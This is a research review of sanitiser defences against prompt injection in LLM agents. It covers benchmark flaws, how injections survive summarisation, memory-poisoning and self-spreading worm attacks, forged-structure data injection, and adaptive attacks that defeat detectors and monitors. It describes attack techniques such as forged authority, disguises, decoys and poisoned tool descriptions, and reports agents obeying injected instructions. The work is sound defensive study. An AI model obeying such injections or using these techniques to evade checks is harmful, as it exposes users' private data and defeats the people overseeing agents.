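Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten fields, including finance and online shopping, with more than 400 tools. An attack succeeds if the agent calls one of the attacker's tools. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer reduced the success rate with GPT-4o from 67.5% to 16.3%. They say some attacks still succeed because several of the attack tools do harmless things, so the Sanitizer doesn't treat requests to use them as injections.

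Das and colleagues report a 0.0% attack success rate for CommandSans\*, but they estimated it without observing the agent's calls. They assumed an attack would succeed if the sanitiser failed to remove the injection properly, and fail otherwise. This leaves out cases in which an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading clean text, so the 0.0% can't be compared with the Sanitizer's 16.3%.

### Faults in the benchmarks

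For each step of a task in ASB, the agent chooses a few tools from a larger set, and ASB then adds the attacker's tool to the selection. The agent can therefore call an attack tool without being told to. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped ASB from adding the tool and let GPT-4o choose from the full set, which still contained the attack tools, the attack success rate fell to 9.25%.

The paper gives the original attack success rate as 73.6%, which makes the fall almost eightfold. However, its detailed results list 73.6% for a run with a simple defence that puts delimiters around tool outputs. The rate without any defence was 67.5%, so the fall is still about sevenfold. With Llama 3.3 70B, the same correction only reduced attack success from 62.6% to 52.9%.

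Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark, rather than the agent's weakness, caused most of the original attack successes. Their Sanitizer results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. With the forced tools still in place, cleaning the text cut the attack success rate with GPT-4o to 16.3%. The agent apparently called the attacker's tool mainly when it was on its tool list and the injected text also recommended it.

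ASB's measure of utility has problems too. Each tool returns a fixed response whatever the agent sends it, and the benchmark only checks whether the agent called the expected tools. Llama 3.3 70B got a perfect score on clean tasks by calling every available tool. An agent that calls an attack tool gets a utility score of zero, even if it also did what the user asked.

#### Impossible tasks in AgentDojo

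In some AgentDojo cases, the injection replaces information that the agent needs. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has overwritten the amount. The agent then fails the task even if it ignores the injection or a sanitiser removes it perfectly. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' corrected version, the injection is added after the bill's contents. In their example, an undefended agent pays the bill correctly but also sends the attacker money.

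Some of AgentDojo's checks on user tasks are too strict. In one task, the user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The check requires Alice's inbox to contain exactly one new message. If the agent sends her the summary and then obeys an injected instruction to send her a link, it fails the check even though she received the summary.

Correcting these faults raised undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% in the Tool Knowledge runs. Attack success hardly changed, going from 34.2% to 34.3%.

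The correction also removes most of the Sanitizer's apparent benefit to user task completion under attack. On the original benchmark, the agent completed 68.0% of user tasks with the Sanitizer, about 7 percentage points more than without it. On the corrected benchmark, it completed 72.6% with the Sanitizer and 72.2% without. Some of the increases in the first table may therefore come from checks that penalise an agent twice for obeying an injection. The Sanitizer still greatly improves safety, reducing the share of attackers' tasks the agent completed from about a third to almost none.

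InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so a low attack success rate there means little by itself. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using InjecAgent or ASB for future evaluations and instead recommend their corrected version of AgentDojo, with stronger attacks.

### Do the results hold for newer agents?

Das and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro much harder to hijack than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. CommandSans\* prevented attacks in about 31% of cases with GPT-4o, 15% with Gemini and 4% with Claude. A sanitiser can add little in this kind of test if the agent already resists most fixed attacks. All three models are now well behind the newest ones, so the current benefit could be smaller still.

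The share of attacks a sanitiser removes depends much less on the agent. Shi and colleagues' three stronger sanitisers left less than 0.5% of the contaminated tool outputs unflagged, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer missed 0.47% of attacks. These miss rates should stay roughly the same if a developer replaces only the agent, as long as the new agent reads similar text. The developer would still have to measure how often the new agent obeys the few injections that get through.

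A 2026 test suggests that defences can still stop the fixed attacks. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent read a tool's output and propose its next action. Before carrying out the action, the system repeats the step with a cleaned version of the output. If the proposal depends on the removed text, the system cleans the agent's context and has it revise the action. On AgentDojo, with three attack types and three closed models, no attack succeeded, and average utility under attack was 76.1%.

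On each model, the strongest defence compared with AgentSentry still let through between 1.5% and 7.3% of attacks on average. AgentSentry's result supports the general finding that cleaning an agent's input can stop AgentDojo's attacks. But AgentSentry also checks the agent's behaviour, so this result doesn't replicate the figures for a sanitiser that works alone.

Newer models' training data may also have included AgentDojo, which would make its injections easier to recognise. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 for this by giving it the beginning of each text and comparing its continuation with the original. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to count as memorised. Bhagwatkar and colleagues replaced their sanitiser with models whose training data ended before AgentDojo's release, and attack success stayed close to zero. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain the older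 results, but each new model would need the same checks.

A bigger problem is that many injections are easy to spot. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured how uncertain GPT-4o was about each word it wrote as a sanitiser, and found almost no difference between clean and attacked text. They think this is because many injections have obvious formatting, such as special tags around the instruction. A real attacker can leave the tags out. The GPT-4o results are therefore probably a better guide to how sanitisers will work with new agents than to how they will handle new attacks.

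## How can an injected instruction survive summarisation?

A summary can leave out every word of the line of white text on the hotel page and still give the attacker what they want. The sanitiser might obey the line, report it, or rewrite it as something that reads like a hotel rule. The attacker can also plant a false deadline instead of an instruction. A design that blocks one of these attacks may do nothing to stop another.

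### The sanitiser obeys the injection

An attacker could address the white line to the sanitiser instead of the agent, asking for a summary that includes a request to forward the booking confirmation. If the sanitiser complies, the agent receives the correct deadline followed by that request, all in the sanitiser's own words.

Ordinary summarisers fairly often follow instructions hidden in the text they summarise. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) hid instructions in web pages and had two open models summarise each page in one paragraph. They checked the results by hand and found that the instruction had affected 41 of 140 summaries by Meta's Llama 4 Scout (29%) and 22 of 140 by Google's Gemma 9B (16%). In one case, an invisible line in the page's metadata told the model to write like a pirate, and its summary of some customer reviews was in pirate speech.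 That is harmless, but an attacker who can change a summary's style can probably also add a sentence to it. The prompt asked only for a summary, so the models might do better if warned about injections.

A text has to work on two models in a row to get past a sanitiser and then hijack the agent. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, designed prompts that can do this repeatedly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the three parts of such a prompt: a jailbreak (wording meant to make the model prioritise this text over its other instructions), a demand to reproduce the prompt in the output, and the attacker's actual goal, such as collecting private data.

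Their worm, Morris II, spreads between e-mail assistants:

1. An assistant automatically stores an incoming message that contains the prompt.
2. Later, while drafting another e-mail, it retrieves the stored message as background material.
3. The model obeys the prompt, and copies both the prompt and some private data into the draft.
4. The recipient's assistant stores the new e-mail, and the cycle starts again.

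The researchers tested this with 2,000 messages from 20 employees at the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that this was a controlled test, not an outbreak on real e-mail systems, and that the private data went to other users in the chain, not back to the attacker. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied the same problem in teams of models that message each other directly.

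With one sanitiser, an injected prompt has to be copied only once to reach the agent. Adding a second sanitiser may help less than expected, because a self-copying prompt reaches it in the same words that worked on the first. If both sanitisers are the same model with the same instructions, nearly every prompt that works on one could work on the other.

Later work has found some defences. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents, where four changes to the architecture cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), adding a warning about self-propagating text to the agent's standing instructions gave some general protection. The paper argues that any such text must contain a request to be passed on, so a warning can describe exactly what to look for. This should also help a sanitiser, although the request can be much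 less conspicuous if the text needs to be copied only once.

Sanitisers that only delete text, such as PromptArmor and CommandSans, can't add a new instruction to the page, but an injection they miss still reaches the agent. A sanitiser that writes text can pass on an injected instruction unless code restricts its output to a narrow field. If that field accepts only a date, for example, the sanitiser can't return anything else, even if it follows the injected instruction.

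### The sanitiser reports the instruction

A summariser can also pass on an injected instruction by reporting it accurately. It might write that the hotel's deadline is 6 p.m. on the day before arrival, and that the page contains a request for AI assistants to forward the booking confirmation to a certain address. The agent then has the complete instruction in its context and may carry it out as if it were a step in the task. Verma and Yadav saw Llama 4 Scout repeat some hidden instructions word for word in its summaries.

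Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, measured how many instructions survive summarising and how many of those an agent obeys. They used ordinary conversation to plant a rule in an agent's long-term memory, such as "always use this tool". The tool had a safe and a risky version, and the rule favoured the risky one. In one variant of the test, a model summarised the conversation before anything was stored in memory.

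| Model | Rule stored without summarising | Rule stored after summarising | Stored rules obeyed (both cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 61.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 63.9% | 100% |

Summarising removed more than a third of the rules, which reduced P(survives) in the earlier formula to a little over 0.6. All the rules that survived were still obeyed, so P(obeyed, given survival) stayed at 1.

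These figures probably overstate the danger when a sanitiser summarises a web page. The planted rule looked like a user's preference, which a memory summary is supposed to keep, and the agent's default instructions gave stored preferences priority. A sanitiser extracting a cancellation deadline doesn't need to keep a rule about tools, and the agent reading its summary is less likely to follow one.

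A warning from the sanitiser that an instruction is suspicious may not stop the agent from following it. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, models sometimes pointed out a malicious instruction and followed it anyway. It is safer for the software to show the warning to the user and keep it out of the agent's context, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues' design does with the Sanitizer's explanation.

Sanitisers that delete text largely avoid the problem because they don't describe what they remove. Extraction avoids it as long as the question is narrow. A sanitiser answering "What is the cancellation deadline?" has no reason to mention the white line, but one answering "What does this page ask its readers to do?" practically has to.

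### The instruction becomes a fact or a rule

The attacker can also write that guests must forward their booking confirmation to a certain address to keep the booking. This sentence describes a hotel policy that the user would want to know about if it were true, and it doesn't mention AI or tell the agent to do anything. An agent acting for her could easily conclude that it should send the e-mail.

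A sanitiser that rewrites content can turn an injected command into a factual statement. Suppose its prompt tells it to keep all information but remove the force of any commands. It might then rewrite an order to forward the confirmation to an address as a statement that the hotel requires confirmations at that address. The statement is more dangerous than the order because it no longer looks like an attack.

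Some evidence suggests that an injected claim can work where an injected order fails. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studied models that read security logs, which record activity on a company's network. Attackers write part of these logs, because the logs store the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. The researchers planted text in such fields and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that had no tools in this test, classify each entry. Every test included 120 malicious entries.

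A direct order to ignore previous instructions and call the entry harmless never worked. But when the planted text claimed to come from a security administrator who had already approved the entry, the model labelled 68% of the malicious entries as harmless. Putting tags around each field and telling the model that the contents were untrusted cut this to 15%. When the researchers kept the tags and also restricted the output to a fixed list of labels, the rate was 33%, so limiting the answer gave no extra protection here. (The planted text also asked the model to mark the entry as harmless, so it wasn't a pure statement of fact.)

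The attack on CommandSans that used a third party's compliance rules belongs to the same class. It was one of 360 submissions in the experts' test, and Das and colleagues argue that its rarity shows how few options attackers have if they can't address an AI. But the figure reflects how seldom the experts tried or found such a wording, not how often it works once an attacker has it.

A date field can't hold an invented rule, so it blocks this attack for the original request. But if the user asks how to cancel, the answer has to describe what guests must do, and a false procedure fits there as well as the real one. Protection then has to come from a later step, such as a policy that lets the agent send private e-mails only to recipients the user has approved.

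### The page misleads without an instruction

A false deadline can get through every design from deletion to schema, because it is a valid date and time and contains no instruction. To detect it, the agent would have to compare the page with another source, such as the terms in the booking confirmation.

The planted text can also be an opinion. Qu and colleagues give the example of a research paper whose text describes it as the best work in its field, which leads an agent to give it a better review. They say PromptArmor partly protects an agent's judgement, because it can remove explicit instructions to be biased, but it isn't required to remove praise. CaMeL doesn't solve the problem either, because its guarantees cover tool calls, and an agent can write a flattering review without making a forbidden call.

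#### Summaries that leave out the attack

An attacker may want the summary to omit something. Pandey and Bhujang tested this by having GPT-4o mini summarise malicious log entries. Their strongest attack imitated the structure around the data by adding a marker suggesting that the log had ended, followed by a forged conclusion that the entry was harmless. In one case, the summary described an obvious attempt to attack a database as routine application traffic.

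The table shows how often each kind of planted text succeeded, as a percentage of the 120 malicious entries.

| Defence | Forged conclusion | Forged authority | Direct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 49 | 7 |
| Tags around each field | 75 | 44 | 5 |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 27 | 35 | 15 |
| Tags and a fixed choice of outputs | 38 | 24 | 0 |

Without a defence, the forged conclusion altered 96% of the summaries. In these, the model left the attack out, described it in milder terms or concluded that no action was needed, but never explicitly labelled it as benign. Pandey and Bhujang count these outcomes together, so we can't tell how many summaries simply left the attack out. They warn that software looking only for explicit "benign" labels would miss nearly all of the altered summaries.

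The small model evidently mentioned attacks in its summaries unless something effective steered it away from them. Planted text made to look encoded succeeded in 0% of cases under every defence, which would be unlikely if the model often left attacks out simply because it wrote poor summaries.

The last row is the most relevant to schemas because the model could only choose from prepared outputs, so no free text could get through. The forged conclusion still made it choose a wrong output in 38% of cases. With 120 entries per test, the keyword filter's apparently better result of 27% could be due to chance. The results also come from one old model and artificial logs, and newer models may well do better.

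A wrong summary can harm a security team even when the model has no tools and no agent acts on the summary, because an analyst may read it and ignore a real intrusion. Similarly, a hotel guest could lose money if the summary leaves out a sentence saying that her cheap room can't be cancelled. A schema can reduce this risk by requiring a value for "refundable" as well as for the cancellation deadline. But someone has to think of the field in advance, and the sanitiser can still fill it in wrongly.

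### False structure makes untrusted data look trusted

Suppose a booking site's software gives the sanitiser a list of comments, each with its author's name, and the user wants only what the hotel has written. A guest can't change the author's name on their own comment, but they can write text that looks like the end of that comment and the start of another by the hotel. If the fake comment includes a deadline, the sanitiser may extract it and attribute it to the hotel.

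Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, distinguish this from an ordinary injected instruction. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. In both attacks, the software places A among the untrusted data, but the model M responds as if it were somewhere else:

Instruction injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

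Agent data injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

In the second case, the agent continues the user's task but uses the attacker's data. A sanitiser that looks for instructions may find nothing to remove.

Older attacks on databases also used false structure, but they had to match the database's syntax exactly, so programmers could stop them by marking punctuation in the data as ordinary text. Language models are less strict about syntax. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, false entries in a common data format succeeded in 41.8% of tests even when the software had marked their quotation marks as ordinary text. The success rate was still 38.8% when the quotation marks were replaced with dollar signs, which mean nothing in that format.

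Choi and colleagues found that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran commands from an outsider's comment that appeared to come from a project's maintainer. The agents asked the user for permission first, but they repeated the false attribution in their explanations, so the user had little reason to refuse. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

#### Which defences stopped it

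The researchers added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent based on GPT-5.2. Without an extra defence, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the benchmark's ordinary injected instructions. This suggests that a newer agent's resistance to injected instructions gives it little protection from false data. Adding a detector did not reduce the attacks' success rate, which was 50.0%.

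The test closest to an extracting sanitiser used CaMeL without its policies. This cut the attack success rate to 25.0%, but the quarantined model still extracted the wrong value in many cases. With the strictest tracking of where values came from, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks when there was no attack, down from 86.5%.

A simpler defence adds a random code to the name of every genuine field, so an attacker must guess the code to forge a matching field. Attack success fell to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks. Most of the remaining attacks added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, a false payment could change the total of a bank statement even though its field names lacked the code.

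Another option is to remove all punctuation that might suggest structure. This reduced successful attacks on data in the common format to 3% or less across six models, but it damages web addresses and file names, and the models' accuracy on clean data fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

Ordinary code could avoid part of the problem by handling the structure. The booking site's software knows where each comment begins and ends, so it could give the sanitiser one comment at a time and attach the author's name to the result afterwards, where nothing in the comment could change it. If the result is a typed value, it also can't contain a forged entry, but if it is free text, the false structure may survive in the summary and mislead the agent that reads it.

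### Deletion leaves something harmful behind

When CommandSans removes an instruction, it can leave behind malicious code that came with it, and the results on BIPIA show how much this can matter. On questions about e-mails, the basic version cut GPT-4o's attack success rate from 68.5% to 5.5%. On programming questions, where Das and colleagues found the leftover code, the rate fell only from 35.5% to 35.0%.

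The agent presumably treated the leftover code as part of the program it was supposed to explain or repair. On the hotel page, the attacker's e-mail address could be left behind. Without the surrounding instruction, it looks like an ordinary contact address, and an agent that later needs to write to the hotel might use it. DataFilter's training partly addresses this, because the correct output omits both the planted instruction and the planted data.

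Removing part of an instruction can also make the rest more effective. In Pandey and Bhujang's log summaries, the keyword filter raised the success rate of direct orders from 5% to 15%. This may be because the filter removed the familiar phrase about ignoring previous instructions, which would have alerted the model, but left the request to call the log entry harmless.

Deletion also joins the text on either side of the gap, so an attacker could write two harmless-looking fragments that form an instruction once the sanitiser removes the words between them. Running the sanitiser on its own output until nothing changes would catch some of these cases, but each extra run takes time and may remove more legitimate text.

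Extraction is better than deletion at removing the material around a planted instruction because it keeps only the information needed to answer the question. An answer about a cancellation deadline, for example, doesn't need the code next to that instruction. But an agent that repairs software needs the code itself, which a schema of dates and numbers can't replace. The remaining options are then to check the code by other means and to run it only in a sandbox.

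### A summary saved to memory acts later

Some agents summarise each conversation when it ends and load the summary into later ones. An injection that gets into this summary can take effect long after the agent has finished with the page that contained it.

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* shows an injected instruction surviving summarisation in Amazon Bedrock Agent, a service for building agents. (Unit 42 is the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.) An attacker tricks the user into giving the agent a malicious web page, whose content manipulates the step that summarises the session. The summary then includes the attacker's instructions, and the service adds them to the agent's prompt in later sessions. According to Automation Switch, Unit 42 published the demonstration in October 2025 and used Amazon's default templates with the service's optional guardrails switched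 off.

In the hotel case, the agent might give the user the correct deadline and do nothing suspicious. But the summary of their conversation records that she wants her booking confirmations forwarded to an outside address. Two months later she books a flight, and the agent forwards the confirmation to that address. The hotel page is no longer in the agent's context, so nothing indicates that the supposed preference came from the page.

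An injection stored in memory can also take effect again in every new session. In Xu and colleagues' tests, malicious rules about tools affected between 97.2% and 100% of later tasks when the agent started each one with an empty conversation. Harmless memories never had this effect. The rules continued to work in every test of more than 30 rounds. Correcting the agent in conversation didn't help, because the rule was still in memory and came back with the next task. A single malicious memory among 100 harmless ones still succeeded in at least 91.7% of cases.

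Xu and colleagues then stored the developer's rules and the user's preferences separately, and told the agent that the rules always take priority. With LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 8.3% for GPT-5 mini and from 97.2% to 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 100% to 63.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With another toolkit, LlamaIndex, Gemini still followed the malicious rule every time. With both texts in their context, the agents sometimes treated a strongly worded preference like a rule.

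A schema that limits the agent's memory to fixed fields, such as the user's preferred currency or whether she wants a window seat, could close most of this route. A web page could still plant a wrong preference, but it couldn't store an order to forward e-mails. Free-text memories need a record of their origin. Qu and colleagues require labels on sensitive data to persist across sessions. Labels on untrusted data should persist too, so that the agent doesn't treat text from a web page as trusted in a later session.

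#### Infections that spread through files

Many agents also keep notes and standing instructions in files. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack in which an infected agent persuades a second agent, over several messages, to add the attacker's text to such a file. The software loads this file into the second agent's system prompt at the start of every session, and the agent treats its contents as authoritative. The file also contains a rule that makes the agent pass the infection on. In one variant, the agent fetches new content from the attacker's server, so the attacker can change the agent's behaviour later without infecting it again.

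According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), the self-copying prompts of 2024 worked only in specific applications and spread by direct message, without lasting from one session to the next. Researchers also built those attacks by hand. The paper describes a fully automated worm that spreads through files between different kinds of agents.

An injected instruction can survive in different words. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an agent that kept an attacker's goal in its memory and wrote it into new documents. In one log, the agent wrote the essential instruction in its own words before it contacted the attacker's server, and the server only lengthened and standardised the text. A filter that looks for the original wording could miss the new version. Because the user's own agent wrote the new documents, the software might also class them as trusted and never send them to the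 sanitiser.

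## How do sanitisers hold up against an attacker who adapts to them?

Sanitisers do much worse when the attacker adapts. Bhagwatkar and colleagues gave an attacker several attempts at each target, with the attack better disguised each time. At least one attempt hijacked the agent in 75.5% of cases with PromptArmor in place and in 30.0% with their own Sanitizer. Both had stopped nearly every attack in the standard tests on AgentDojo.

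### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

The injections in a benchmark are wordings that worked on some agent in the past. A developer can adjust a sanitiser's prompt or training until these wordings fail, but the resulting low attack success rate applies only to those wordings. An attacker who finds that the white line on the hotel page no longer works can write a different one.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested spotlighting and sandwiching, two defences that change the agent's prompt, against fixed and adaptive attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%. When a program kept revising the injections in response to the results, more than 95% succeeded against both defences.

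Something similar had already happened in image recognition, where researchers repeatedly published defences against doctored images that others then broke with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test of this kind can prove a defence robust. At most, a test can show that a determined attempt to break the defence failed.

### What the attacker may know and see

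Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how the system works. That assumption is realistic for sanitisers, because anyone can download DataFilter, and PromptArmor consists of an off-the-shelf model, a prompt and some matching code. An attacker who plants a line on the hotel page can't see how the guest's sanitiser handles it, but they can run a similar sanitiser on their own computer and revise the line until it gets through.

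Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. An attacker with the most access has the model's weights and can calculate how a change to the text would affect the output. An attacker with less access sees the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs, and one with the least sees only the final output. The researchers assume plenty of computing power at every level, because they are testing whether anyone can break the defence, not how long it takes.

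These adaptive attacks all run in a loop. The attacker writes candidate injections, scores them against the defended system, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. Either a language model or a person can do the writing.

Knowing how a defence works can help even an attacker who already succeeds often. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. An attacker who searched for injections without knowing this design succeeded in 76% of cases. The success rate was 95% when the attacker knew the design and added a condition so that the injection took effect only in the run with the user's real request.

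### Disguises and decoys

Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran their test in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. The attacker has three stages and moves on to the next only if the previous ones have failed:

1. The attacker uses AgentDojo's Tool Knowledge attack unchanged.
2. The attacker tries seven prepared disguises. Some present the injection as a note from the user or an entry in a task list. Others put it in a trusted-looking wrapper, sometimes next to an obviously malicious decoy.
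3. A language model revises the injection over ten rounds. It has a short description of the defence and examples of earlier successes and failures, and it sees how the defence responded to its last attempt.

The table shows the share of all cases in which each stage produced the first success, in percent.

| Stage | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard attack | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| 2. Prepared disguises | 64.0 | 12.5 |
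| 3. Ten rounds of revision | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Total | 75.5 | 30.0 |

(The paper's caption calls the stage figures numbers of attacks. If they are counts out of the Slack workspace's 105 cases, the totals are about 72% and 29%.)

In one successful attack, a web page contained a decoy and an instruction labelled as a verified request from the user. The Sanitizer deleted the decoy but kept the instruction, explaining that it appeared to be legitimate information about the user, and the agent carried out the instruction. A real request from the user would never arrive inside a web page, so a better prompt might have prevented this mistake. The Sanitizer had marked the page as unsafe, so software that discarded all such pages would have stopped the attack, but the user would have lost the rest of the page too.

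PromptArmor failed mainly at the second stage, where the prepared disguises succeeded in about 70% of the remaining cases (64 of 92). The third stage succeeded in a fifth of the remaining cases against the Sanitizer (17.5 of 87.5) and an eighth against PromptArmor (3.5 of 28). One reason for the difference may be that only the hardest cases were left for PromptArmor by then. But the Sanitizer's lead might also shrink if the attacker had more rounds.

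Ten rounds is a small budget for an attacker, so the 30.0% is best read as a lower bound. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known automatic attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a phrase of 20 tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues are more positive, writing that the Sanitizer's losses were non-trivial only at the third stage, although it had already lost one case in eight at the second.

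They also write, in both the abstract and the conclusion, that their firewalls achieve "perfect security" on public benchmarks. That claim covers only the benchmarks' own attacks, and it is too strong even for those, since 16.3% of the attacks in Agent Security Bench succeeded. The Slack results are a clearer warning, because the Sanitizer had a perfect score there until the attacker was allowed to try a different attack.

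### Why PromptArmor's own test gave a different answer

Shi and colleagues also tested PromptArmor against what they call adaptive attacks, and 0.34% succeeded. They used AgentVigil, a program that generates variants of an attack and builds on the ones that work. It revised its templates based on how often they succeeded against the defended agent and on how many tasks they worked. The researchers then tested the five best templates, and the 0.34% is again a combined rate.

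AgentVigil adapted to the results of its attempts, but it does not appear from the description to have used any knowledge of how PromptArmor works. Such a program also learns very little from success rates if nearly every attempt fails. The templates it developed against PromptArmor were weak even against an agent with no defence, succeeding in only 37.0% of cases, compared with 70.5% for templates it had developed against undefended agents.

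Someone wrote the seven disguises by thinking about how to mislead a model that looks for injections, without running a search. So an attack can be adapted to a type of defence before the test starts, and a program that revises its attacks thousands of times can still miss the idea that works.

The two tests differed in other ways too. Shi and colleagues used all of AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the sanitiser. The version of PromptArmor in the three-stage test may have been weaker, since it let through 8.0% of the standard attacks, while the original with a strong model let through less than 1%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own design. These differences probably explain part of the gap between 0.34% and 75.5%, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

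### Human experts against CommandSans

Das and colleagues asked human experts to attack an e-mail agent protected by CommandSans, the sanitiser that labels and deletes instructions to an AI. The agent could read, search and send messages. The experts had its source code and lacked only the trained weights of CommandSans.

Each attacker could place one e-mail in the inbox. The user then asked for a summary of messages about the bank UBS. The attacker won if the agent sent the summary to one outside address or sent specified malicious content to another. Attackers could turn the sanitiser off to check whether an attack worked without it. With the sanitiser on, they could see which words it had removed and revise the e-mail. Someone attacking a stranger's agent would rarely get such detailed feedback unless they had their own copy of the sanitiser.

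Of the 360 submissions, 34.4% succeeded without a defence and 2.8%, or about ten, succeeded against CommandSans. The attacks that succeeded against CommandSans used only punctuation inside words and, in one case, a demand presented as a third party's compliance rules.

The 2.8% is a share of submissions, and a determined attacker's chance of eventually getting in is probably much higher. Many of the submissions were poor attacks, since about two thirds failed even with the sanitiser off. An attacker who can see why an e-mail failed needs only one that works, and the experts found several.

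After the challenge, Das and colleagues trained the second version, CommandSans\*, partly to deal with the punctuation attacks. The attack success rate fell to 1.7%, but attackers had no chance to adapt to the new version, so this is another result for fixed attacks. That rate corresponds to about six successes, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the new version stops all the earlier punctuation attacks, because only one attack had used the other strategy. Perhaps the new version misses some attacks that the old one caught.

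### Optimised attacks

Wang and colleagues tested DataFilter mainly against attacks that a person can write from a template. The most tailored of these uses the user's request to make the injection look relevant, so it adapts to the task but not to the filter. They excluded optimised attacks, in which a program searches for an effective string of tokens, because they considered these harder to carry out, particularly against the closed models they expect DataFilter to protect.

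This is reasonable for the agent, because the attacker usually can't get its weights. But the attacker must also get past DataFilter, whose weights are public, so they can optimise an injection against the filter directly and use ordinary persuasive wording for the agent. The automatic search mentioned earlier did find injections that got past DataFilter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced optimised attacks can break all existing defences, and recommend their filter for the short and medium term.

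*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reports attacks on 12 defences. The team chose the method they thought most likely to work on each defence, using gradients (calculations from a model's weights), reinforcement learning, automatic search and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

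| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Extra training of the model | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96–100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except PIGuard (71%) |
| Checks with a hidden test | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON in 95% |

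None of the 12 defences is a sanitiser. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model, not to stop injections. The paper therefore doesn't show that adaptive attacks succeed against 90% of sanitised agents, and it has no results for typed fields or CaMeL's policies.

The detectors are the closest comparison, because sanitisers that delete injections must also detect them. CommandSans uses the same general kind of model as most of the detectors. The search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and CommandSans would also produce such a score for each token. A similar search would probably do well against CommandSans, but this is a prediction.

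Sanitisers that see the user's request have an advantage, because many of the successful injections looked harmless without context. For example, one injection against Protect AI's detector presented deleting a file as part of a company's procedure for moving a calendar appointment. A sanitiser that knew the user had only asked about her appointments might have removed that instruction. But attackers can also exploit the user's request. An injection that got past sandwiching described the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. DataFilter and the Sanitizer, which judge relevance, could have trouble with a claim like this.

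People were still better attackers than the programs. On a selection of the scenarios, the automatic search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Testing a sanitiser only against automatic attacks therefore leaves out the strongest ones.

### Attacks through text the sanitiser doesn't read

An attacker can also look for text that never goes through the sanitiser. In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the attack in a tool's description. If a user asks an agent to summarise a project report, for example, the poisoned description makes the agent open a file containing a secret key instead, although both the report and the tool's code are harmless.

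Their program, GRAFT, starts with an ordinary tool description and finds places where the attacker's value, such as the path of the secret file, could fit. A language model rewrites those places, and the program tests the new description on an agent with made-up user requests. It then revises the wording based on what went wrong. The finished text contains no obvious command and presents using the attacker's value as the tool's normal behaviour.

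Dai and colleagues tested this against the Minimizer and Sanitizer together, with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B as the agent. The attack success rate stayed at 93.8% on one benchmark and fell from 100.0% to 88.9% on another. On the third, where the user's request already specified the correct value, it fell from 88.0% to 64.0%. The success rate of a simple template attack on the third benchmark fell much further, from 72.6% to 20.2%.

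The Sanitizer never reads tool descriptions, so these figures don't show that GRAFT can fool a sanitiser. Only the Minimizer had a real chance to stop the attack. It removed the secret file's path when the description ordered the agent to use it, but kept the path when the description presented it as a standard setting.

VIGIL's sanitiser does read tool descriptions, and one of its rules is to delete any sentence that gives a specific value for the agent to use. That rule might work well against GRAFT, but Dai and colleagues don't list VIGIL among the defences. A developer can at least run descriptions from outside suppliers through a sanitiser rather than treat them as part of the trusted software.

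### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

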